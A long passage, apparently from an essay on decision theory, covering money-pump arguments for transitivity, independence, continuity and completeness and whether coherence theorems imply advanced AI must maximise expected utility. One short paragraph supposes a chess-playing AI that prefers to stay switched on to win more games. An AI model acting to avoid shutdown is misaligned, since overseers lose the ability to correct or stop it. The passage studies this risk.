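| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

X gives her a better cup than Y on red, and one she likes equally well on blue and green. Y gives her a better cup than Z on green and ties on the other colours, and Z gives her a better cup than X on blue and ties on the other colours. If she prefers one gamble to another whenever it is at least as good on every colour and better on one, her preferences between the gambles run in a circle. But if the three colours are equally likely, all three gambles give her the same chance of each cup. A defender of her preferences can say that she should be indifferent between the gambles, and that an agent like her shouldn't compare them colour by colour.

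Neither method covers every violation of transitivity. Someone might weakly prefer A to B and B to C, but have a preferential gap between A and C. These preferences don't form a cycle, and adding small payments doesn't turn them into one. Gustafsson therefore first uses a separate money pump to argue for completeness, which rules out such gaps. His argument for transitivity thus depends on his argument for completeness.

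Without completeness, these pumps support a more limited requirement: if a chain of weak preferences leads from X down to Z, the agent must not strictly prefer Z to X. An agent with preferential gaps can satisfy this requirement and still have no utility function.

### The defence of intransitive preferences

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" may itself be intransitive, in which case someone who judges each pair of options correctly could have cyclic preferences. For example, many years of pain seem worse than a single year of slightly more intense agony. The series can continue, with each pain slightly milder and much longer than the last, until it reaches a mild headache that lasts for an enormous time. Each pain seems worse than the one before it, yet many people think that the year of agony is worse than a mild headache of any length.

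Temkin suggests that which considerations matter can depend on which options we are comparing. We compare two pains by duration when they are close in intensity, and by intensity when they are far apart. The candidate likewise chooses between contracts by prestige when the salaries are close and by salary when they are not. Rabinowicz gives a similar example of people who save time by walking across a lawn. One more crossing never makes a visible difference, so crossing always seems worthwhile, but enough crossings ruin the grass, and everyone would prefer the lawn as it was.

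If each comparison is well grounded, the possibility of losing money may not be enough to show that an agent's preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz compares the agent with a couple who share their money but decide separately. If the wife prefers B to C and the husband prefers A to B and C to A, a trader can take money from the couple by dealing with each of them in turn, although neither has cyclic preferences. He thinks a person who decides at different times may be in a similar position. But the couple lose money because they disagree, while the candidate has the same preferences at every offer. Gustafsson argues that someone who agrees with her later self in this way should be able to avoid the loss.

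Those who want to keep transitivity have to reject at least one of the comparisons between pains. Many would reject the last, on the grounds that nobody can imagine a headache that lasts for a billion years. A money pump doesn't show which comparison to give up, since reversing any one of the candidate's three preferences would save her $20.

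## An agent whose choices under risk break independence or continuity

An agent can rank all its sure outcomes without a cycle or a preferential gap and still fail to maximise expected utility, because of how it chooses between lotteries. The best-known example is a pair of choices Allais published in 1953. In the usual dollar version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain (L1) and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (L2). The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million (L3) and a 10% chance of $5 million (L4), with nothing otherwise. Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3.

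### Why no utility function fits

If a utility function fits the preference for L1, then:

u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M) + 0.01u($0)

Subtracting 0.89u($1M) from both sides gives:

0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0)

The preference for L4 requires:

0.10u($5M) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0)

Subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides gives the first result in reverse:

0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1M)

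So no utilities fit both choices, however cautious the person is or however little the extra $4 million matters to her. To see where independence fails, imagine that an organiser draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. On tickets 1 to 11, both choices are between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Independence requires an agent to ignore tickets 12 to 100 when making each choice, but people with Allais's pattern take them into account.

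The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* defends choices that break independence. It compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians eventually dropped without contradiction, and argues that the last column matters because it determines the agent's overall risk. In the first choice, she would have to give up a guaranteed fortune to gamble. In the second, she will probably get nothing whatever she does, so she may as well try for the larger prize.

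Expected utility can account for choosing L1 over L2 and L4 over L3 if getting nothing feels worse after turning down a sure million. If $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million 2, nothing without regret 0 and nothing with regret −10, then L1 has an expected utility of 1 against 0.99 for L2, and L4 has 0.2 against 0.11 for L3. An agent with these utilities satisfies independence, because ticket 1 now has different outcomes in L2 and L4. But this explanation doesn't cover someone who expects no regret and makes the same choices because they care about the overall risk.

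### A plan the agent later wants to abandon

Now suppose the organiser draws the ticket and first announces only whether its number is 11 or lower. If it is higher, the agent gets $1 million. If not, she chooses between a sure $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Before the draw, planning to take the million amounts to choosing L1 and planning to gamble amounts to choosing L2. She prefers L1, so she plans to take the million. But if she prefers the gamble once she hears that her number is 11 or lower, she will want to abandon her plan.

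If she prefers the sure million instead, we can change the tree so that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. She then plans to take the gamble, since she prefers L4 to L3, but will want the million when she reaches the choice. She avoids both conflicts only if she is indifferent between the million and the gamble.

*On The Independence Axiom* describes how a trader can profit from the conflict. Suppose an agent prefers the gamble to the million and starts with L2. The trader first charges her a small fee to replace L2 with L1. If the ticket drawn is numbered above 11, she gets the million. If it is 11 or lower, she pays a second fee to swap the million for the gamble. In both cases she ends up with what L2 would have given her, minus the fees she paid.

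*Money pumping*, an older forum post, calls this kind of scheme a "weak" money pump. The trader needs a new lottery each time, whereas the dean can take the job candidate through the same three contracts repeatedly until her money runs out. The post also notes that an agent can look ahead and adjust her choices. If she foresees swapping back to the gamble, she has no reason to pay the first fee.

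### The money pump for independence

Gustafsson's scheme exploits an agent who has foresight by offering the bad trade first. The agent who prefers the gamble to the million would start with L1 and proceed as follows.

1. **First choice.** The trader offers to end the matter for $100. If she accepts, she gets $999,900 whichever ticket the organiser draws. If she refuses, she waits for the draw.
2. **The draw.** If her number is above 11, she gets $1 million and the trader makes no more offers.
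3. **Second choice.** If her number is 11 or lower, the trader offers her the gamble in exchange for her million. She prefers the gamble, so she accepts.

By backward induction, she predicts at the first choice that refusing will lead to L2. She prefers L1 to L2, and if she prefers it by more than $100, she also prefers a sure $999,900 to L2, so she pays. She could have had $1 million for certain by refusing both offers, but she pays the trader to withdraw an offer she knows she would accept.

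The premises are the same as in the Upfront Money Pump, including decision-tree separability and the claim that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could keep for free. Gustafsson doesn't assume completeness or transitivity here, so the pump also works on agents that violate those axioms.

This pump requires a strict preference between the million and the gamble. Gustafsson has another that works on people who have only Allais's two preferences. Suppose the agent holds a coin toss that gives L2 on tails and L3 on heads. The trader asks for $1 and promises to make no more offers if she pays. If she refuses, he will offer, after the coin lands, to improve her lottery for $2, replacing L2 with L1 or L3 with L4. She would accept either trade, so if she refuses to pay the $1, she will in effect hold a coin toss between L1 and L4, less $2.

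That coin toss gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, the same chances as the coin toss she already has. She is therefore choosing between losing $1 and losing $2 with the same chance of each prize, and she pays the $1. This argument depends on the extra premise that she prefers the smaller loss when the chances are the same, which even someone who dislikes risk can accept.

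Gustafsson uses the same pump against a pattern of preferences that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black for a $100 prize, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. The only difference between the two choices is that a yellow ball wins nothing under either option in the first and $100 under either option in the second, so these people are also letting an outcome that both options share affect their preferences.

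### What the pump leaves out

The first pump rules out only outright reversals, in which an agent prefers X to Y but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. It doesn't apply to an agent that prefers a guaranteed prize to nothing but is indifferent between nothing and a 50% chance of the prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has to exclude that agent too.

Gustafsson excludes the tie by showing that it leads to a reversal. The agent will still prefer the prize to nothing if it has to pay a small fee for the prize. It should also prefer a half chance of the prize without the fee to a half chance of the prize with the fee. Since it is indifferent between nothing and the half chance without the fee, by transitivity it prefers nothing to the half chance with the fee. The agent therefore prefers the prize with the fee to nothing when the prize is certain, but prefers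 nothing when the chance is a half, so the first pump applies.

This argument requires completeness, transitivity and the premise that a fee makes a lottery worse even if the agent might not have to pay it. Gustafsson pointed out in an earlier paper, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, that arguments for the versions of independence strong enough for expected utility need notably stronger assumptions. The money pumps therefore don't support the four axioms separately, and an agent that can defend its preferential gaps also has a way to resist the full independence axiom.

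### Hammond's derivation and Machina's reply

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derives independence from two requirements on how an agent would behave in every possible decision tree, without appealing to a trader or any losses. At any point in a tree, the agent must choose as it would if the tree began there. If two trees offer the same set of lotteries, the agent must end up with the same lottery in both.

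In one tree, the agent chooses immediately between pX + (1−p)Z and pY + (1−p)Z. In a second tree, chance comes first, so that the agent gets Z with probability 1−p and otherwise chooses between X and Y. The first requirement implies that the agent chooses X in the second tree exactly when it would choose X over Y in a simple choice. Planning to choose X in that tree yields the lottery pX + (1−p)Z, and planning to choose Y yields pY + (1−p)Z, so both trees offer the same two lotteries. The second requirement then implies that the agent chooses pX + (1−p)Z in the first tree exactly when it would choose X over Y, as independence requires. The same requirements also give a complete and transitive ranking, and if the agent's behaviour is continuous, the agent must maximise expected utility.

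Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replies that the first requirement assumes what Hammond wants to prove. If an agent's preference between X and Y depends on the rest of the lottery, the agent has no reason to ignore the rest once chance has ruled it out. On Machina's view, the agent has borne that risk, and having borne it can still affect what the agent prefers, just as what someone ate for lunch can affect what they want for dinner.

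When told that her number is 11 or lower, an agent like Machina's would remember that tickets 12 to 100 would have given her a million. She would still compare L1 with L2, and would keep the million as planned. Unlike a resolute agent, she wouldn't be acting against her preference at the time. Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs applies to her too, but someone who rejects independence can reasonably doubt it, because that view permits caring about what might have happened.

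The charge of circularity seems right. Hammond shows that anyone who finds his requirements obvious must accept independence, but he can't persuade someone who already rejects it. But Machina's view also has a difficulty, because the agent needs to know how far back to look. If the risks in a lottery still count after the draw, perhaps the risks she took while driving to the lottery office should count too, and her choice could depend on where we start the decision tree.

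### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends Allais's pattern with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. The formula belongs to a family that the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982. It starts with the utility of a lottery's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. If x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best:

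REU(L) = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

The function r rises from 0 to 1 and describes how much the agent cares about a chance of improvement. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives improvements less weight than their probability, so a 0.1 chance gets a weight of only 0.01.

Suppose an agent has r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. The four lotteries then have these values:

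| Lottery | Risk-weighted expected utility | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| L3 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| L4 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 | 0.2 |

An agent that maximizes risk-weighted expected utility shows Allais's pattern, whereas maximizing ordinary expected utility with the same numbers would lead it to prefer L2 and L4. Its preferences are complete and transitive because risk-weighted expected utility assigns each lottery a single number. It also never prefers a lottery that gives it a lower chance of reaching some level of utility and no better chance of reaching any other.

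This agent is vulnerable to Gustafsson's money pump. It values the gamble on its own at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it would swap $1 million for it. If its utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, it will pay the trader any amount below $9,900 to withdraw the offer to swap.

To avoid the loss, the agent must refuse both the fee and the later gamble. It could do this by sticking to its plan or, as Machina suggests, by letting the risks it has already borne affect its preferences. *On The Independence Axiom* claims that an agent that predicts its own later choices is safe from money pumps, but this is true only of schemes like the one with two fees. In Gustafsson's pump, the agent pays because it correctly predicts what it would do. An agent without foresight would refuse the $100 fee, expecting to keep the million, and then take the gamble if its number was 11 or lower. It would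 avoid the sure loss but end up with L2, which it ranked below paying the fee.

A programmer could build either kind of protection into an artificial agent. The essay mentions research on "updateless" agents, which choose in advance a policy that covers every possible observation and don't reconsider it after observing something. Such an agent could rank policies by risk-weighted expected utility as easily as by expected utility. It would keep the million after hearing its number, because keeping it was part of the policy it ranked highest.

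### Refusing any chance of a harm

To argue for continuity, Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death to get the second bar. Suppose she also prefers two bars with one square missing to a single bar. By transitivity, she would then give up a square to remove any risk of death from a lottery that otherwise gives her two bars.

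Suppose she has two bars and a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying. A trader offers to remove the risk in exchange for a square of chocolate, and she accepts. She would give up the same square if the risk were a trillion times smaller. She almost always gains nothing from the trade, since she would have lived and kept both bars anyway. But in one case in a trillion the trade saves her life, so the scheme isn't quite a money pump, which would leave her worse off whatever happened.

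Gustafsson therefore needs a new premise, that it is irrational to pay a fixed price for a change that is arbitrarily unlikely to make any difference. He allows that this may be less plausible than his premise about sure losses. Someone who thinks death is infinitely worse than losing a square of chocolate can say she is getting good value. Gustafsson answers that she should then pay any finite price for the smallest reduction in her risk of death, which he finds fanatical, but he accepts that an infinite difference in value might justify this. His argument is therefore weakest against the agents most likely to violate continuity on purpose.

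He also gives an example of preferences that no money pump can turn into a sure loss. An agent with these preferences compares two lotteries first by their chance of the worst outcome, then by their chance of the next worst, and so on. Its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity. An optimistic counterpart would pay a fixed price for any chance, however small, of some wonderful outcome.

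Hammond's argument doesn't establish continuity either, since he adds it as a separate assumption. *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* allows decision trees to include probabilities that are positive but infinitely small, and Hammond's requirements still lead to independence. With further assumptions, they lead to a form of lexicographic expected utility, in which lower priorities only break ties.

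### How much independence adds

We can draw each lottery over $0, $1 million and $5 million as a point in a triangle, with a corner for each prize. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and suitably continuous, we can draw contours connecting the lotteries it considers equally good. These contours can have many shapes, but independence requires them to be straight and parallel.

Going from L1 to L2 moves 11 percentage points of probability away from $1 million, with 10 going to $5 million and 1 to nothing. Going from L3 to L4 makes the same change. An expected-utility maximiser's contours are straight and parallel, so the same change always leads to a better lottery or always to a worse one, which rules out Allais's pattern. Risk-weighted expected utility allows the contours to bend. Another group of theories lets them fan out but keeps them straight, so an agent indifferent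 between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

*On The Independence Axiom* takes the number of such theories as evidence that independence is too strong. Their number is weak evidence about rationality, because researchers developed several of them to describe how people actually choose. But the theories show that an agent can rank every lottery consistently without maximising expected utility.

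Such an agent could still be dangerous in the way Omohundro feared. Suppose a chess program maximizes risk-weighted expected utility, and its utility increases with the number of games it wins. If staying switched on gives it a better chance of reaching any given total, it will prefer to stay on, whatever the exact shape of its risk function r.

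## An agent that cannot rank two options

An agent that maximises risk-weighted expected utility can compare any two lotteries, because its formula gives each one a number. Completeness requires this of every agent, and the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Wald all assume completeness. In an online essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that money pumps give us little reason to expect advanced AI to satisfy it.

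His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose a woman strictly prefers neither, and still strictly prefers neither when a dollar bill is added to the egg. As with the extra pound on the nurse's salary, this shows that she has a preferential gap and isn't indifferent.

Decision theorists call a small improvement to an option a sweetening, and a small worsening a souring. If an agent is indifferent between two options, sweetening or souring one of them will always make it prefer one to the other, but an agent with a preferential gap between them will still have no preference after at least some sweetenings and some sourings.

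### Why having to choose isn't enough

The woman has to take either the egg or the album, so it may seem that her preferences must be complete. On this view, if she always takes the same one, she prefers it. If she tosses a coin, or takes the egg on some days and the album on others, she must be indifferent.

The last step is a mistake, because someone with a preferential gap may also toss a coin. To tell a gap from indifference, we have to look at her choices from several pairs. Suppose she always takes the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone, but only sometimes takes the album over the egg, and only sometimes takes the album over the egg plus a dollar. If she were indifferent between the album and the egg, she would always take the egg plus a dollar over the album.

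*Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that it is computationally hard to test whether choices from a given collection of menus fit an incomplete preference. An observer who can't choose the menus may therefore find it hard to tell an agent with an incomplete preference from one whose choices don't fit any such preference.

Gustafsson says that completeness requires only that an agent have some way of reaching an opinion about any two options if it compares them, not that it already have an opinion about every pair. He likens this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without having every sum stored. The woman with the egg and the album doesn't meet even this requirement, because she has made the comparison and still has no ranking.

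### A set of utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent her preferences, though no single function can. She weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. Robert Aumann studied expected utility without completeness in 1962. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that such a set exists if an agent's preferences between lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity.

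Suppose two functions are enough for the woman, and write each option as a pair of utilities:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A (the egg) | 3 | 1 |
| A− (the egg, less a small charge) | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| B (the album) | 1 | 3 |

Both functions rank A above A−, so she strictly prefers A to A−. They disagree about A and B, so she has a preferential gap between those two, and for the same reason she has one between A− and B. Adding 0.1 to both of the egg's numbers doesn't remove the gap, since 1.1 is still less than 3. After twenty such additions the egg would be at (5, 3), and she would prefer it to the album.

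We can also combine the functions into one by giving the first a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w. The egg then has a utility of 1 + 2w, the egg less the charge has 0.9 + 2w, and the album has 3 − 2w. Any w between 0 and 1 gives a complete ranking that respects all her strict preferences. The egg ranks above the album if w is more than 0.5 and below it if w is less than 0.5, and her preferences don't determine which w to use.

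### The money pump for completeness

The standard money pump for completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, has two offers. The woman starts with the egg and knows both offers in advance.

1. A trader offers her the album in exchange for the egg. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may accept.
2. If she has accepted, he offers her the egg back for the album and a small charge. She doesn't prefer the album to A−, so she may accept again.

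If she accepts both swaps, she ends with A− when she could have kept A. Her preferences permit each swap, but the first makes sense only for weights up to 0.5 and the second only for weights of 0.525 or more, so no single weight supports making both.

This pump is non-forcing, because she can refuse either offer without acting against her preferences. Gustafsson points out that it is also a poor way to make money, because she may accept the first offer and refuse the second. The trader would then have given her an album for an egg, which he may not have wanted to do.

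### Thornley's rule

Thornley suggests a rule she can follow to be sure of avoiding the loss: once she has turned down an option X, she never chooses an option that she strictly disprefers to X. She can still swap the egg for the album. But once she has turned down the egg, she will not take the egg less a charge, so she keeps the album. She has no preference between the album and the egg less a charge, so the rule doesn't make her act against a preference.

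Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against a strict preference. Suppose she first chooses between taking X and moving on to a second choice between Y and Z, and that she strictly prefers Y to Z. The rule conflicts with her preferences at the second choice only if it excludes Y, which it would do because she strictly prefers X to Y. By transitivity, she then also strictly prefers X to Z, so moving on could lead only to something worse than X. She could have predicted this at the first choice, so she would have taken X and never reached the second. The same reasoning covers longer series of choices.

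The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance what trades she will face, and that she can reason by backward induction. The proof fails without transitivity. Suppose she strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a preferential gap between X and Z. She might turn down X, intending to get Z. At the second choice, the rule forbids Y, so she must take Z even though she prefers Y.

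An agent who doesn't know what options are coming might turn down X and then find that every remaining option is worse. Thornley answers that this loss would be due to her ignorance, not to a defect in her preferences. Gustafsson likewise requires that his own money pumps not depend on the agent's ignorance.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen develops a more general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), building on the philosopher Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as the agent never strictly prefers Z to X when a chain of weak preferences leads from X down to Z. This condition, called Suzumura consistency, is the same limited requirement that the money pumps against cycles support when we don't assume completeness.

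Under Bradley's choice rule, Strong Maximality, the agent first discards every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then discards any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. The second step makes a difference only if the agent's preferences are intransitive.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans and adds a memory of earlier options. At each choice, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences. If there are several, it picks one that wasn't strictly worse than any plan available earlier. After the woman has swapped the egg for the album, both B and A− are acceptable, but A− was strictly worse than A when she started, so she keeps B. She uses her memory only to choose among plans that she already finds acceptable, so the rule can't make her choose against her preferences.

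Petersen distinguishes two standards. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. Every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable.

Opportunism covers a case that Thornley's rule doesn't. Suppose the woman can keep the egg, or give it up and then choose between the album and the egg plus a dollar. If she keeps the egg, she misses out on a free dollar. Thornley's rule permits this because she hasn't previously turned anything down. Dynamic Strong Maximality forbids it because one available plan leads to the egg plus a dollar, which is better for her than the egg alone. She may still choose either that plan or the one that leads to the album.

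Petersen proves the following results for Suzumura-consistent agents:

| How the agent chooses | When there is no uncertainty | When there is uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Maximality, one choice at a time | Unexploitable | No result |
| Naive choice with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Opportunistic | Opportunistic, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
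| Sophisticated choice with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Opportunistic | Opportunistic |

The first result holds even if the agent has no foresight. A forcing pump must lead the agent around a cycle that includes a strict preference, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles.

The naive agent picks an acceptable plan and reconsiders at each step. Petersen shows that a plan it accepts at the start stays acceptable at later steps, and that it never comes to accept a continuation it would have rejected at the start. The condition about chances excludes cases such as a lender who makes a loan only if she predicts that the agent will repay it, because the agent's chance of getting the money then depends on what it plans to do afterwards.

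Sophisticated choice also covers that case, but it has to be modified first. Backward induction requires the agent to predict each later choice, which it can't do from its preferences when there is a preferential gap between the options. Petersen uses a method from Rabinowicz, in which the agent splits the problem into one version for each way the later choice might go, solves each version, and compares the solutions. This method guarantees opportunism when combined with Dynamic Strong Maximality, but not with Strong Maximality alone.

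The case of a resolute agent is even simpler, because the agent sticks to a plan it found acceptable at the start. So a preferential gap doesn't by itself lead to dominated strategies under any of these approaches to planning.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson gives a money pump for completeness that he considers forcing. The woman gets up to four offers, and the series ends as soon as she accepts one. A−− is the egg minus two charges, and B− is the album minus one charge.

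| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | B | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | She keeps A |

The pump relies on a principle of precaution. Under this principle, it is irrational for the agent to move on if doing so can't lead to anything she prefers to what she can have now, but might lead, through individually permissible later choices, to something worse.

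At the fourth offer, she may take B− or keep A. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with B−, which is worse than B, or at best with A, which she doesn't prefer to B. So she would take B. At the second offer, she would then be choosing between A−− and B, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, or at best with B, which she doesn't prefer to A−. So she takes A− and pays for an egg that she could have kept by refusing all four offers.

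Gustafsson derives the precaution from the two-offer pump. Swapping the egg for the album and then the album for A− is irrational as a sequence, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. By the time of the second swap, the agent can no longer end up with the egg alone. Under decision-tree separability, that loss has no bearing on the second choice, and A− is permissible. The first swap must therefore be irrational. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so the first swap is irrational even if she then keeps the album.

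If she follows Thornley's rule, the four-offer pump doesn't work. She has turned down A−, so she won't take A−− at the second offer. She can accept B at the third. If she refuses B too, she won't take B− at the fourth, so she keeps A. She ends with the egg or the album and pays nothing.

The rule breaks separability because it makes her later choices depend on options that are no longer available. But Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice doesn't apply here. The resolute job candidate has to turn down a contract she prefers at the time, whereas the woman with the album only has to use her past choices to break a tie.

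Gustafsson considers someone who is certain that she will break later ties in a safe way. He answers that the first swap is still irrational, since separability permits her to depart from her tie-breaking rule later. This is hard to accept, because if she is certain that she will keep the album, she has no reason to worry about ending up with A−, and the swap does her no harm. Someone committed to separability may still accept the conclusion, but a forecast about AI also needs a reason why machines would ignore their past choices, since a programmer could make an agent remember what it has turned down.

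### Whether the rule fills the gap

Another objection is that the rule avoids the pump by giving the woman the preference she lacked. If she always takes the album over A− once she has turned down the egg, it is unclear how this differs from coming to prefer the album.

Even if we count this as a new preference, it covers only one comparison, and she still doesn't have a utility function. Suppose the trader cancels the charge, so she is choosing between the album and the egg again. The rule no longer excludes the egg, and she may take either. If he adds a dollar to the egg, she may still take either. A utility function would have to give the album the same utility as the egg both with and without the dollar, which is impossible if she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

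Thornley replies that whether the rule creates a preference depends on what we mean by "preference". If preferring B to A− means only reliably choosing B over A−, then the rule does create one. But we might also require that an agent with this preference takes opportunities to make B more likely and A− less likely. An agent can follow the rule without doing that.

One of his readers noticed a problem with this reply. If she doesn't mind shifting some probability from the album to A−, which is the egg less a charge, the trader can offer her a coin toss between them once she has given up the egg. The toss has expected utilities of 1.95 on both functions. She doesn't strictly prefer the egg, at (3, 1), to the toss, so Thornley's rule permits it, and half the time she ends up with A−. If she had instead tossed a coin at the start between keeping the egg and taking the album, her expected utilities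 would have been 2 on both functions. Dynamic Strong Maximality excludes the later toss if the earlier one was among her available plans, but Thornley's simpler rule doesn't.

A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes a similar complaint about Petersen's rule. He thinks the agent in effect picks a complete set of preferences when it picks its plan, and acts on them from then on. For example, if the woman swaps the egg for the album and keeps it, any weight below 0.5 fits everything she does.

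Petersen replies that the option she chooses doesn't show which others she would have been unwilling to choose. If she takes the album when she could have had the egg with a dollar, we can't conclude that she prefers the album, because she might choose the egg and the dollar if she faced the same options again. He is right that a utility function that fits one series of choices may not fit the next. But we could still predict the rest of a series from the plan she is following, as the critic correctly says, and this matters if an agent makes a single plan for everything it will ever do.

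### Completeness by trading

A commenter on Thornley's essay offered to supply the missing axioms. For transitivity, he used the standard money pump against cycles. For completeness, he argued that if an agent can't compare two goods, he could swap the agent's goods in whichever direction helped complete a cycle. He expected the agent not to object, since it had no preference either way. He claimed that these two arguments, together with the complete class theorem, amount to a coherence theorem.

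The second argument assumes that an agent will accept any swap that it has no preference against. The woman's preferences allow her either to swap the album for A− or to refuse, and she refuses if she follows Thornley's rule. The first argument establishes only that strict preferences must not form a cycle, which is weaker than transitivity. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences within each state are complete and transitive, and neither argument establishes this.

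The commenter then asked for an example of a powerful agent that is neither dominated nor an expected-utility maximiser. He compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which can't lose anything it values because it values nothing. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, in which case its preferences are complete, whereas an agent with preferential gaps has strict preferences and acts on them. Another participant described an agent that collects apples and bananas, and weakly prefers one bundle to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit. This agent has no fixed rate of exchange between the two fruits, but it will take any free fruit it can get, and with a rule like Thornley's it won't end up with fewer apples and no more bananas than it could have had.

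The example meets the commenter's request in principle, although collecting fruit is much simpler than running a company. It also counters the view that agents with gaps differ only trivially from expected-utility maximisers, because the collector has a gap between any two bundles where one has more apples and the other has more bananas.

### Opaque sweetening

Under uncertainty, it isn't always obvious what counts as a dominated strategy for an agent with preferential gaps. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes will hold the egg and which the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. The woman knows all this but can't see inside the boxes.

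| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | egg and $1 | album and $1 |
| Right box | album | egg |

Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. Two plausible principles give different answers:

- **Stochastic Dominance:** she must prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of outcomes that she prefers. Both boxes give her an even chance of the egg or the album, but the left one adds a dollar in each case, so she must prefer it.
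- **Statewise Maximality:** she may lack a preference against a gamble if it is guaranteed not to lead to an outcome she disprefers. If the coin landed heads, she has no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album. If it landed tails, she has none between the album with a dollar and the egg. So she need not disprefer the right box.

One argument for the second principle is that she already knows she would have no preference if she could see inside both boxes. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), reject this appeal to full information and argue for Stochastic Dominance. Their argument uses transitivity, the sure-thing principle, and the claim that comparing gambles by their chances is appropriate at least when all the outcomes are comparable.

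Using a set of utility functions gives the same answer. If the dollar adds 0.1 to both numbers, the left box has an expected utility of 2.1 under both functions, and the right box has 2. The left box is higher on every function in the set, so any agent with this kind of representation must strictly prefer it. Someone who accepts Statewise Maximality and sees nothing wrong with taking the right box must therefore reject this representation, and so must reject at least one of the conditions that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok start from.

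The example also makes it harder to apply the claim that advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies. Taking the right box wastes a dollar if we compare the boxes by their chances, but not if we compare them separately for heads and tails. With complete preferences, the two comparisons can't conflict in this way.

### Are there no coherence theorems?

Thornley defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. He reviews the results that writers on AI cite, from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to Wald's, and finds that none of them states this. He also finds that Omohundro overlooks completeness in his proof, and so treats preferences without cycles as if they ranked every option.

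He is right about these results, and an agent with preferential gaps and a suitable choice rule is a counterexample to the general statement. No utility function represents the preferences of the woman with the egg and the album, but she never pursues a dominated strategy if she follows Dynamic Strong Maximality and knows what choices she will face. So no theorem fits Thornley's definition unless it adds assumptions about how agents choose.

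The title is more sweeping than this. One reader called it "just straightforwardly wrong", and it is wrong on Arbital's broader definition, since Dutch book theorems show that an agent suffers a penalty unless its credences are consistent. Gustafsson's premises could also be turned into a theorem, but it would apply only to agents that ignore their past choices and take his kind of precaution.

Thornley also says that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity depend on completeness. This is true for the full axioms of transitivity and independence, but the money pumps against cyclic preferences and against outright reversals under risk work even on agents with preferential gaps.

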